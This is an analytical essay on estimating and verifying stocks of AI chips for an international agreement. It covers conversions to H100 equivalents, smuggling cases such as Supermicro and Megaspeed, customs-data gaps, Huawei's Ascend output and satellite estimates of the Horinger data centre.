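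### From a count of chips to a measure of computing power

Even an exact count of chips doesn't measure computing power, because chip models differ so much in performance. The usual conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) compares 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, the 215,200 A100s that Epoch AI estimates were sold in the third quarter of 2022 equal about 67,900 H100e. Epoch AI converts 20,656 of Google's older and much weaker TPU v4i chips into 1,440 H100e, or about 0.07 each. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, about 33 times as much as a v4i.

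This affects how inspectors should choose their sample. Suppose a company lists 90,000 TPU v4i and 10,000 TPU v7 chips, and has secretly moved 1,000 of the v7s. The missing chips are only 1% of the company's chips but almost 8% of its computing power. If inspectors gave every chip an equal chance of being picked, they would need 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If they chose chips in proportion to computing power, they would pick mostly v7s and would need only 37.

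An inspector also can't tell a chip's computing power from its die identifier alone. Nvidia makes the H100 die with 144 processing blocks and switches some off, partly so that it can sell dies with small defects. One version of the H100 has 132 blocks switched on and another has 114. The H20, the weakened chip for China, uses the same die design with only 78 switched on. A list of dies would need to include the finished product each die went into and, for a chip such as the B200, link the two dies in each chip. Otherwise the count could be twice the number of chips, as in Nvidia's announcement about Blackwell.

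Failed chips also complicate the count. Plutonium-239 loses only about 0.003% of its mass to radioactive decay in a year, but Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years. A list of all the chips ever made therefore already includes many that no longer work. A failed chip in a server still counts as an item, though it has no computing power. An owner could also claim that a missing chip had failed and been scrapped. Baker suggests that inspectors could watch owners destroy old chips, or make them store the chips until they are obsolete.

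Even for chips in perfect condition, the total depends on which kind of performance the analyst measures. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU it shipped went from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Running a trained model depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which the usual conversion to H100e ignores.

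The H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e when measured by 8-bit operations, but it has more memory than the original H100 and reads that memory about 20% faster. A treaty that measured stocks only in H100e would count 100,000 H20s as 15,000 H100s, even though they might match several times that many H100s on some work.

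## Can production records show where the chips went?

If inspectors find that a state's reactors made 1,000 kg of plutonium, the state has at most 1,000 kg, unless it also had a hidden reactor or got plutonium from abroad. How many AI chips a country makes doesn't limit how many it has, because companies sell chips across borders, and a country with no chip factory can own a million.

Sales records help a little because they list a buyer. But Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries (Tom's Hardware). It also reports revenue by customers' billing location (Tom's Hardware, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*), and the chips may be in another country. Governments can lose track of chips too. When Singapore investigated a shipment of servers in 2025, minister K. Shanmugam said officials did not know whether Malaysia was the servers'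 final destination or a stop on the way (Fortune, 2025).

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China. One of them, Wally Liaw, had co-founded the American server maker Supermicro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations but doesn't name Supermicro.

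Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for the company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The two men and the company's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming the company as the end user to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff.

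The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the conspirators had filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. They allegedly staged thousands of these dummies in all. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed the third man, a broker named Willy Sun, with an associate as they allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

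Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for 2 November 2026 and Chang is still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went through a Thai company to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

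If the prosecutors are right, most of the paperwork was accurate. Supermicro built the servers, the buyer paid for them, and a carrier delivered them to Southeast Asia. Only the documents about who would use the servers were false. An analyst using these records would have estimated world chip output correctly but put the chips in the wrong country.

The case also shows that lying about where chips went after delivery takes far fewer people than lying about how many exist. Third-party records are hard to falsify when many companies would have to join the lie, which is true of chip counts but less so of destinations. In this case, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers played no part, and the manufacturer's compliance team was allegedly deceived.

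Inspectors could have caught the deception by switching on a dummy server and finding that it did not work. Prosecutors also say that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers, so comparing its orders with its data centre space and electricity supply would have raised questions before any inspector visited.

### Megaspeed and a gap of 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to a Bloomberg investigation reported by the Thai news outlet Thairath, customs data from those two countries show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to the same investigation, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about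 50,000, or 37%, fewer than the company imported.

As with any inventory difference, the cause is unclear. Smugglers may have taken the chips to China, but some could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not catalogue. The two counts may also refer to different dates or units. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, and if any of the 136,000 were dies counted as chips, as in Nvidia's own Blackwell announcement, the true gap is smaller.

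American and Singaporean officials have been examining whether Megaspeed passed chips on to China. Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia found no evidence of diversion and said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. However, Megaspeed emerged from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Tom's Hardware. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

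In November 2026 a rack of 72 Blackwell chips was found in a Shanghai data centre. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and that the buyer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte has not named the buyer, so the link does not establish that Megaspeed was involved. The 72 chips would also account for almost none of the gap.

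As with the Shanghai rack, once someone has found a chip, they can use its serial number to identify the first buyer. Sales records are much less useful for finding chips after they are sold, because the manufacturer may not know about any later buyers. After the rack was discovered, Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers so that the authorities could monitor what happened to the chips. The government evidently had no complete list of who had the chips that had gone to Malaysia.

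A restricted chip found in China may have been sold there under licence rather than smuggled. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license some sales of chips up to the level of the H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips. An inspector who found an H200 in Shanghai would need to check it against the licences. The Blackwells in Gigabyte's rack are too powerful to qualify under that rule.

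### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI tried to estimate the total in two ways. Smugglers have to divert each chip from a legitimate supply chain and then sell or transfer it to a user in China, so one half of the model estimates diversions outside China and the other half estimates resales inside it. In principle, the two estimates should match.

The diversion half starts from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. These contain allegations about roughly 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. In outline, the calculation is:

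**smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that are true ÷ share of smuggling detected**

Of the 282,000 alleged H100e, Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. Because neither figure is certain, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the total to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves 152,000, and that investigators and journalists have detected about 24.5% of all smuggling, which raises the estimate to about 620,000. The full simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

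Most of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100e and 60% gives about 250,000. Varying reporting accuracy across its whole range, from 61% to 94%, only changes the estimate from about 470,000 to 730,000.

Epoch AI gives the detection rate a range of 10–80% with a median of 25% in the main text, but a range of 10–60% with a median of 24.5% in a note. The model probably uses the range in the note. If the researchers chose a lognormal distribution, as they did for the number of sellers in China, a range of 10–60% would have a median of 24.5%, while 10–80% would have a median of about 28%. The choice mainly affects the low end of the simplified estimate, which a detection rate of 80% would bring down to about 190,000.

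Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on a sensible analogy with other crimes, using estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

Dividing by a single detection rate is also risky when two companies make up about 90% of the alleged total. Very large schemes may be much easier to notice than small ones. If so, investigators may already know about most of the large ones, and multiplying their chip counts by four would greatly overstate the total. The method also magnifies any doubt about a large case. The simplified estimate falls to about 440,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's 111,000 missing H100e went to China and rises to about 800,000 if all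 of them did, a range more than three times the amount in dispute.

### The resale estimate and how far it is a separate check

The resale half follows a method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The evidence is mostly press reports, such as a July 2024 investigation by the Wall Street Journal, which found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them.

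For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers of smuggled chips, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking values near the geometric mean of each range, 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each would total 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, so dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 146,000.

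For 2025 the range is wider, at 20 to 200 sellers. The model also allows for much larger sellers between April and July that year, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million of them through one seller, Gate of the Era.

This half gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two halves, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the resale figure because both halves have a small chance of very high values, which pull up the averages.

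Five press cases appear in both halves, but they account for only about 9,200 H100e, or 3% of the alleged diversions. There may be a larger overlap between the Supermicro servers and the chips in the Financial Times report, which repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products, but Epoch AI could not tell how many were the same. No chip is counted twice, because the model averages the two halves instead of adding them. But the shared evidence makes the halves less independent, so averaging them adds less precision, and the combined interval may be too narrow.

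For the same reason, agreement with earlier estimates is weak support. Grunewald and Fist put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, built on their figure to reach 452,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI also modelled the resale half of its estimate on Grunewald and Fist's work, so the three estimates are closely related.

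If the low end of Epoch AI's interval is right, most smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or investigation. If the high end is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI computing power. Better production records alone would not show which end is closer to the truth, because the production total already includes every smuggled chip.

Production records would be more useful if inspectors could also count the chips everywhere else. They could subtract those from the world total, and the remainder would be an upper limit on what China or anyone else might be hiding. But any error in the other counts would also affect the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of the chips owned by the cloud company Oracle from its category for other owners. This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%, an error larger than the central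 estimate of all chips smuggled to China.

### Comparing two countries' customs figures

When a server crosses a border, customs officials on each side should record it. Even if the exporter hides the server, a Chinese importer may declare it honestly, because selling restricted chips is not illegal in China. If this happens often, China will record more imports from the exporting country than that country records as exports to China.

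In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion.

Malaysian officials have found shipments that would produce this kind of gap. In October 2026 they seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, that were passing through the free trade zone at the country's main airport on their way from one Asian country to another. Officials said the servers had been falsely declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). In an American case, Alan Hsu, owner of the Texas company Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said shipments of H100s and H200s were to travel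 under labels such as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

But the gap could also have innocent explanations. Malaysia builds servers as well as buying them. Supermicro's new factory in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. Customs offices commonly record imports by country of origin and exports by the destination known to the exporter. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore, even though everyone reported truthfully.

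The two countries may also classify the same goods differently. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that in July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other across three categories that cover AI products. The United States recorded most of this trade in one category, while Taiwan recorded more in each of the other two. Comparing only one category would have shown a large gap, even though the totals were about equal.

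Customs categories are also broad. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) explains that trade data record the finished product, not the chips inside it. Tom's Hardware notes that the codes alone cannot distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. Some of the $3.8 billion may therefore have been ordinary servers that anyone could legally sell to China. Gaps of this sort are also common in trade statistics. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a large one between American and Chinese figures, caused partly by US importers underreporting their imports.

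An analyst could test some of these explanations. If the goods went through Singapore, Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore should be large enough to account for them. Where customs data include the number of units, the average price would also help indicate whether the shipments were AI servers, because an eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary server costs far less.

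Even if smuggling explains the whole $3.2 billion gap, that sum would buy only about 140,000–180,000 H100e at the prices implied by the Supermicro and Financial Times cases, or roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000. Prosecutors and journalists may have already identified some of those chips, so adding the customs gap to the other evidence could count them twice.

Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover much less. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. In Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS also found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. It counted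 only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it missed any that traders described as something else, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low.

Chinese tax records can include larger sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, Bloomberg found invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Nobody has established where Sharetronic got them. The invoices are good evidence that the chips reached China, but such records belong to the Chinese government, so outsiders would have trouble using them routinely.

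### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate how much of the world's AI computing power each country has received since 2022. It estimated that the United States received 72% and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

Smuggling can distort shares of this kind. If a server enters Malaysia under its real description and leaves for China as "electric components", Malaysia's total still includes it. If the Chinese importer declares it correctly, China's total includes it too, and an analyst who doesn't correct for this will count the same server twice. If the importer also gives a false description, only Malaysia's total includes it.

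Customs data are also evidence only of where a chip is, which may not be the country whose companies own it or use it. Suppose a Singaporean company installs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents all of them to a developer in China:

| Question | Country in this example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Malaysia | Customs declarations, site inspections |
| Who owns them? | Singapore, unless the company is a front | Invoices, lists of assets, company registers |
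| Who uses them? | China | Rental contracts, payments, login records |

If a treaty limited each country's chips without specifying which of these it meant, all three governments could say that the 10,000 chips belonged to someone else.

The three measures differ in practice as well. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. This figure is close to the 72% share for the United States but measures something different, because these companies also own data centres abroad. Epoch AI also notes that most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use.

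A state must physically have plutonium to build a bomb with it, but a Chinese company can remotely train a model on chips in Malaysia. Megaspeed rents many of its chips to Alibaba, which US rules permit as long as the chips stay outside China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such arrangements, and even an exact count of the chips in China would understate how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

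Location still matters, because a government can cut off foreign users of the chips in its territory. If China withdrew from an agreement, it could take over every data centre in China, but Malaysia could disconnect Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia. An agreement meant to prevent a sudden breakout would therefore need to track where chips are, while one meant to limit what developers train from month to month would need to track who uses them.

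Tracking how chips are used would require records that neither chipmakers nor customs offices have. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the finished models home without moving the chips.

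## What is left of the advantage when a state makes its own chips?

Outsiders have records of most countries' AI chips because most countries buy them from foreign companies. China buys chips abroad but also makes its own. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, manufactures dies for them. Most of the buyers are Chinese, and Huawei runs some of the chips in its own data centres.

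If Beijing wanted to hide 100,000 of these chips, it could give orders to the designer, the foundry and the buyer, so an inspector would learn little by comparing their records.

### Estimating Huawei's output without its accounts

The revenue method fails for Huawei, which publishes neither the revenue nor the price of its Ascend chips. The closest substitute is a Financial Times report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure would mean 375,000 chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for one of Huawei's newest models, but more than 800,000 at $9,000 each. Revenue may also exclude chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres.

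Epoch AI therefore starts from other analysts' unit counts, which vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascends, the investment research firm Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis 805,000. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000 (200,000 of the older 910B and 600,000 of the 910C), giving SemiAnalysis more weight because its work was far more detailed. Their combined computing power is estimated at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

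That interval looks too narrow. If the Commerce Department were right, Huawei would have made at most about 155,000 H100e, even if every chip was a 910C. Epoch AI reasonably suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), the SemiAnalysis report that gives the 805,000 figure, also dismisses the department's number. But the interval mostly reflects confidence in one research firm, whose count nobody outside Huawei can check.

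The output of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that also uses SMIC, is much easier to count because the company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. According to its 2025 annual report, it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436, including small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of the units sold were these smaller chips, which leaves roughly 110,000 AI chips. Even if that split is wrong, Cambricon can't have sold more than 117,436 AI chips unless the report is false.

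The 2024 figures are harder to interpret. The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 units that year and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI treats the extra 14,000 as small chips, but both totals cover all products, so Cambricon may instead have sold some older stock. Some outside evidence supports Epoch AI's figure of 25,000 AI chips. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be the internet company ByteDance, provided 79% of its 2024 revenue, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 chips, or 80% of 25,000.

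All of this still depends on the company's own statements. A government that wanted chips nobody could count could order them from Huawei instead.

### The dies that TSMC made for another customer

Huawei's chips have relied on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. US export rules barred Huawei from having TSMC make those dies, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around the rules in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, which it stockpiled and used through 2024 and 2025.

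The two figures are compatible, though neither comes from TSMC or a government. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, so around 80 fit on a wafer. Assuming a wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million dies. About 73% of them would have to work to give 2.9 million, which is plausible for TSMC. The two estimates may not be independent, since Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's work elsewhere, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were known to be independent.

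The number of TSMC dies is very large compared with Huawei's output. A 910B needs one processor die and a 910C needs two, so all the Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 contained about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied all of these chips, even if a fifth had failed in packaging. SMIC was also making some Ascend dies, but at that point Huawei still relied largely on dies made outside mainland China.

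TSMC would have kept ordinary commercial records of such an order, including the number of wafers, the delivery dates and the payments, and these could be complete and correct in every detail except the customer. An inspector would not have found the dies by adding up SMIC's output or by searching TSMC's files for Huawei's name. In the Supermicro case, the alleged lie concerned the end user of finished servers. Here the wrong name entered the records at the factory, so people could copy it into every later document in good faith.

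However, a front company can't hide a chip's design from TSMC, which needs the full layout of a die to make it. Inspectors could therefore compare the layouts in TSMC's files with that of a known Ascend chip, whatever the customer's name. This is the obvious search to run, though it would require access to some of the industry's most closely guarded files.

Analysts could also use teardowns to estimate Huawei's total output. Suppose TSMC's files showed that it had made 2.9 million dies for Huawei, and inspectors opened a random sample of Ascends and found that 60% of the dies came from TSMC. If Huawei had used all of its TSMC dies, the total would be about 4.8 million dies. A random sample would be hard to get, because analysts outside China can open only the few chips they manage to buy.

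Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 Huawei was still getting networking chips and data centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. Feith (2026), who advocates stricter export controls, warned a US Senate committee in the testimony *AI and the American Dream* that the rules may still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

### Counting memory

HBM has been the best evidence outsiders have had of how many chips Huawei could make, because until recently almost all of it came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million foreign stacks, most of them before US restrictions took full effect at the end of 2024. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million of them.

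Epoch AI used a version of the stock equation to work out how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Gigabytes of HBM |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 166 million |
| Used in earlier chips, including packaging losses | 122 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 million |

After further packaging losses of 20%, the remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. But the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in either. It would be enough for 410,000 chips if Huawei got 90% of the stacks, but only 150,000 if it got 70%.

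Smuggled HBM is harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked at two distributors that allegedly sent restricted HBM to China, treated their unusually high monthly revenues as sales of smuggled HBM, and divided by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the volume. It calls the result highly speculative.

Even with a perfect count of HBM, inspectors would have underestimated Huawei's chip output in 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends the next year without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects about 1.5 million, but it counts enough HBM for only half of them. The rest are the 950PR, a new model that Huawei designed to avoid the shortage and that probably uses a slower type of memory related to the kind found in phones. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, with computing power calculated from its conversion factors.

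| Chip in 2026 | Memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only about a third of these chips, with a little over 40% of the computing power, contain memory that a foreign company would have a record of making.

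### Yield and imported machines

An outsider might try to estimate production from SMIC's factories instead. The main obstacle is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, a large die is more likely to contain one:

**yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)**

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12%. The same calculation gives about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer 950. The higher yield is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

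SMIC doesn't publish its yields for Ascend dies, two of which go into each 910C. An analyst who somehow learned that it had processed 10,000 wafers with 80 dies each still wouldn't know whether they held enough working dies for 72,000 910Cs, at a yield of 18%, or 200,000, at a yield of 50%.

Total capacity is an even looser guide, because SMIC also makes phone chips with the same processes. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, of which Ascends would need at most 20,000. If SMIC used all of its advanced capacity for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, which is too high an upper limit on Huawei's output to be useful.

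SMIC does depend on imported machines, and the companies that sell them keep records outside China. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's own spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Like North Korea's purchases of aluminium tubes, these purchases are poor evidence of how much the buyer has made. The sellers' records may also become less complete, because Huawei has set up an equipment company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and some restricted machines could reach China through third countries.

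SMIC's success also weakens the case for relying on a handful of factories and on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to reconstruct chip output. SMIC makes Ascend dies without those machines by printing the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, some of which ASML could still sell to China in 2025. Feith refers to dozens of factories reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei, so inspectors would have many more places to visit.

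### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, the figure would be around 1% through 2028.

Feith cites a lower estimate from IFP, a Washington think tank, of the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 1–2% of American output. If a B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100e, the top of that range is about 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate.

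In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* went further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures this is wrong, because a hundred times Huawei's 2025 output would be 53 million H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia even in 2028. The two organisations may use different baselines, perhaps because one leaves out chips with foreign parts.

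All three agree that Huawei is far behind. That may be all an official setting export policy needs to know, but an inspector needs much more precision, because a 10% error in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be 88,000 H100e, more than the capacity of one of Huawei's large data centres.

### Horinger seen from above

That data centre is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100e and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts. A summary of the accompanying report, published in November 2026, puts its capacity at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI).

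The researchers followed the site in satellite images from the clearing of the land in October 2023. They first checked which parts of the site had enough cooling for AI chips, and found that one of its three zones did not. Then they looked for signs that the cooling was running. Moving fan blades leave coloured smears in the images, and working towers can give off visible vapour. In March 2026 they could see cooling towers on Building 4 but no vapour, and a crane still stood over the building, so they judged that it wasn't yet fully in use. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so they counted it as operational. They counted Building 5 as operational by 18 August.

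Epoch AI's researchers estimated the power from the cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power. The second estimate depends on which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumes Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, which use more electricity than Nvidia's chips for the same work. If the buildings contained Nvidia H100s, 170 megawatts would be enough for roughly 140,000 of them. The assumption is sensible because Huawei owns the site and sells Ascends, but the satellite images can't confirm it. The researchers also needed information from the ground, such as company disclosures and a report that servers filled about 76% of the racks in the area.

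Horinger's 81,000 H100e are only about 11% of the 710,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. To check the total this way, analysts would need to find the rest, including chips in small or shared data centres that don't look unusual from above.

### Two estimates of China's total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* appeared in two parts in 2026. In the first, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

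| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users rent or control | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. It would be narrower if the errors were independent, since some would probably cancel out. But Zakaria takes his Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, so they depend on the same few analysts.

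In the second part, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated demand. He added up the work that Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to video surveillance, and calculated that it would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle much of the time, so he divided by 55% to get 431,000. He added 128,000 for training new models, which brought the total to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of China's stock was in use, which implied a total stock of 2.8 million.

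The two men didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither could have adjusted his answer to match the other's. (Corvino quotes Zakaria's total as about 2.7 million, slightly below the figure in Zakaria's own article.) The match is still weak evidence, because Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He based the 20% on conversations and on what others commonly propose, and he says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

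His calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. He divides 558,000 by 20%, which he defines as the share of all chips running at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. By his own figures, about 271,000 H100e are running at an average moment, across training and everyday use. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half his published total and well below the bottom of Zakaria's range.

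More than a third of Zakaria's total is also outside China, so an inspector interested in what Beijing could seize would start from the remaining 1.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations but 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones, so a baseline declaration would have to specify which operations it counts.

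### Would a classified programme leave a trail?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft, claims that even classified projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels. This is largely right for imported chips, because Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers will have counted them whoever the buyer is. But tracing the chips may lead only to a front company, as tracing Huawei's dies led to Sophgo, and inspectors would still have to find the chips.

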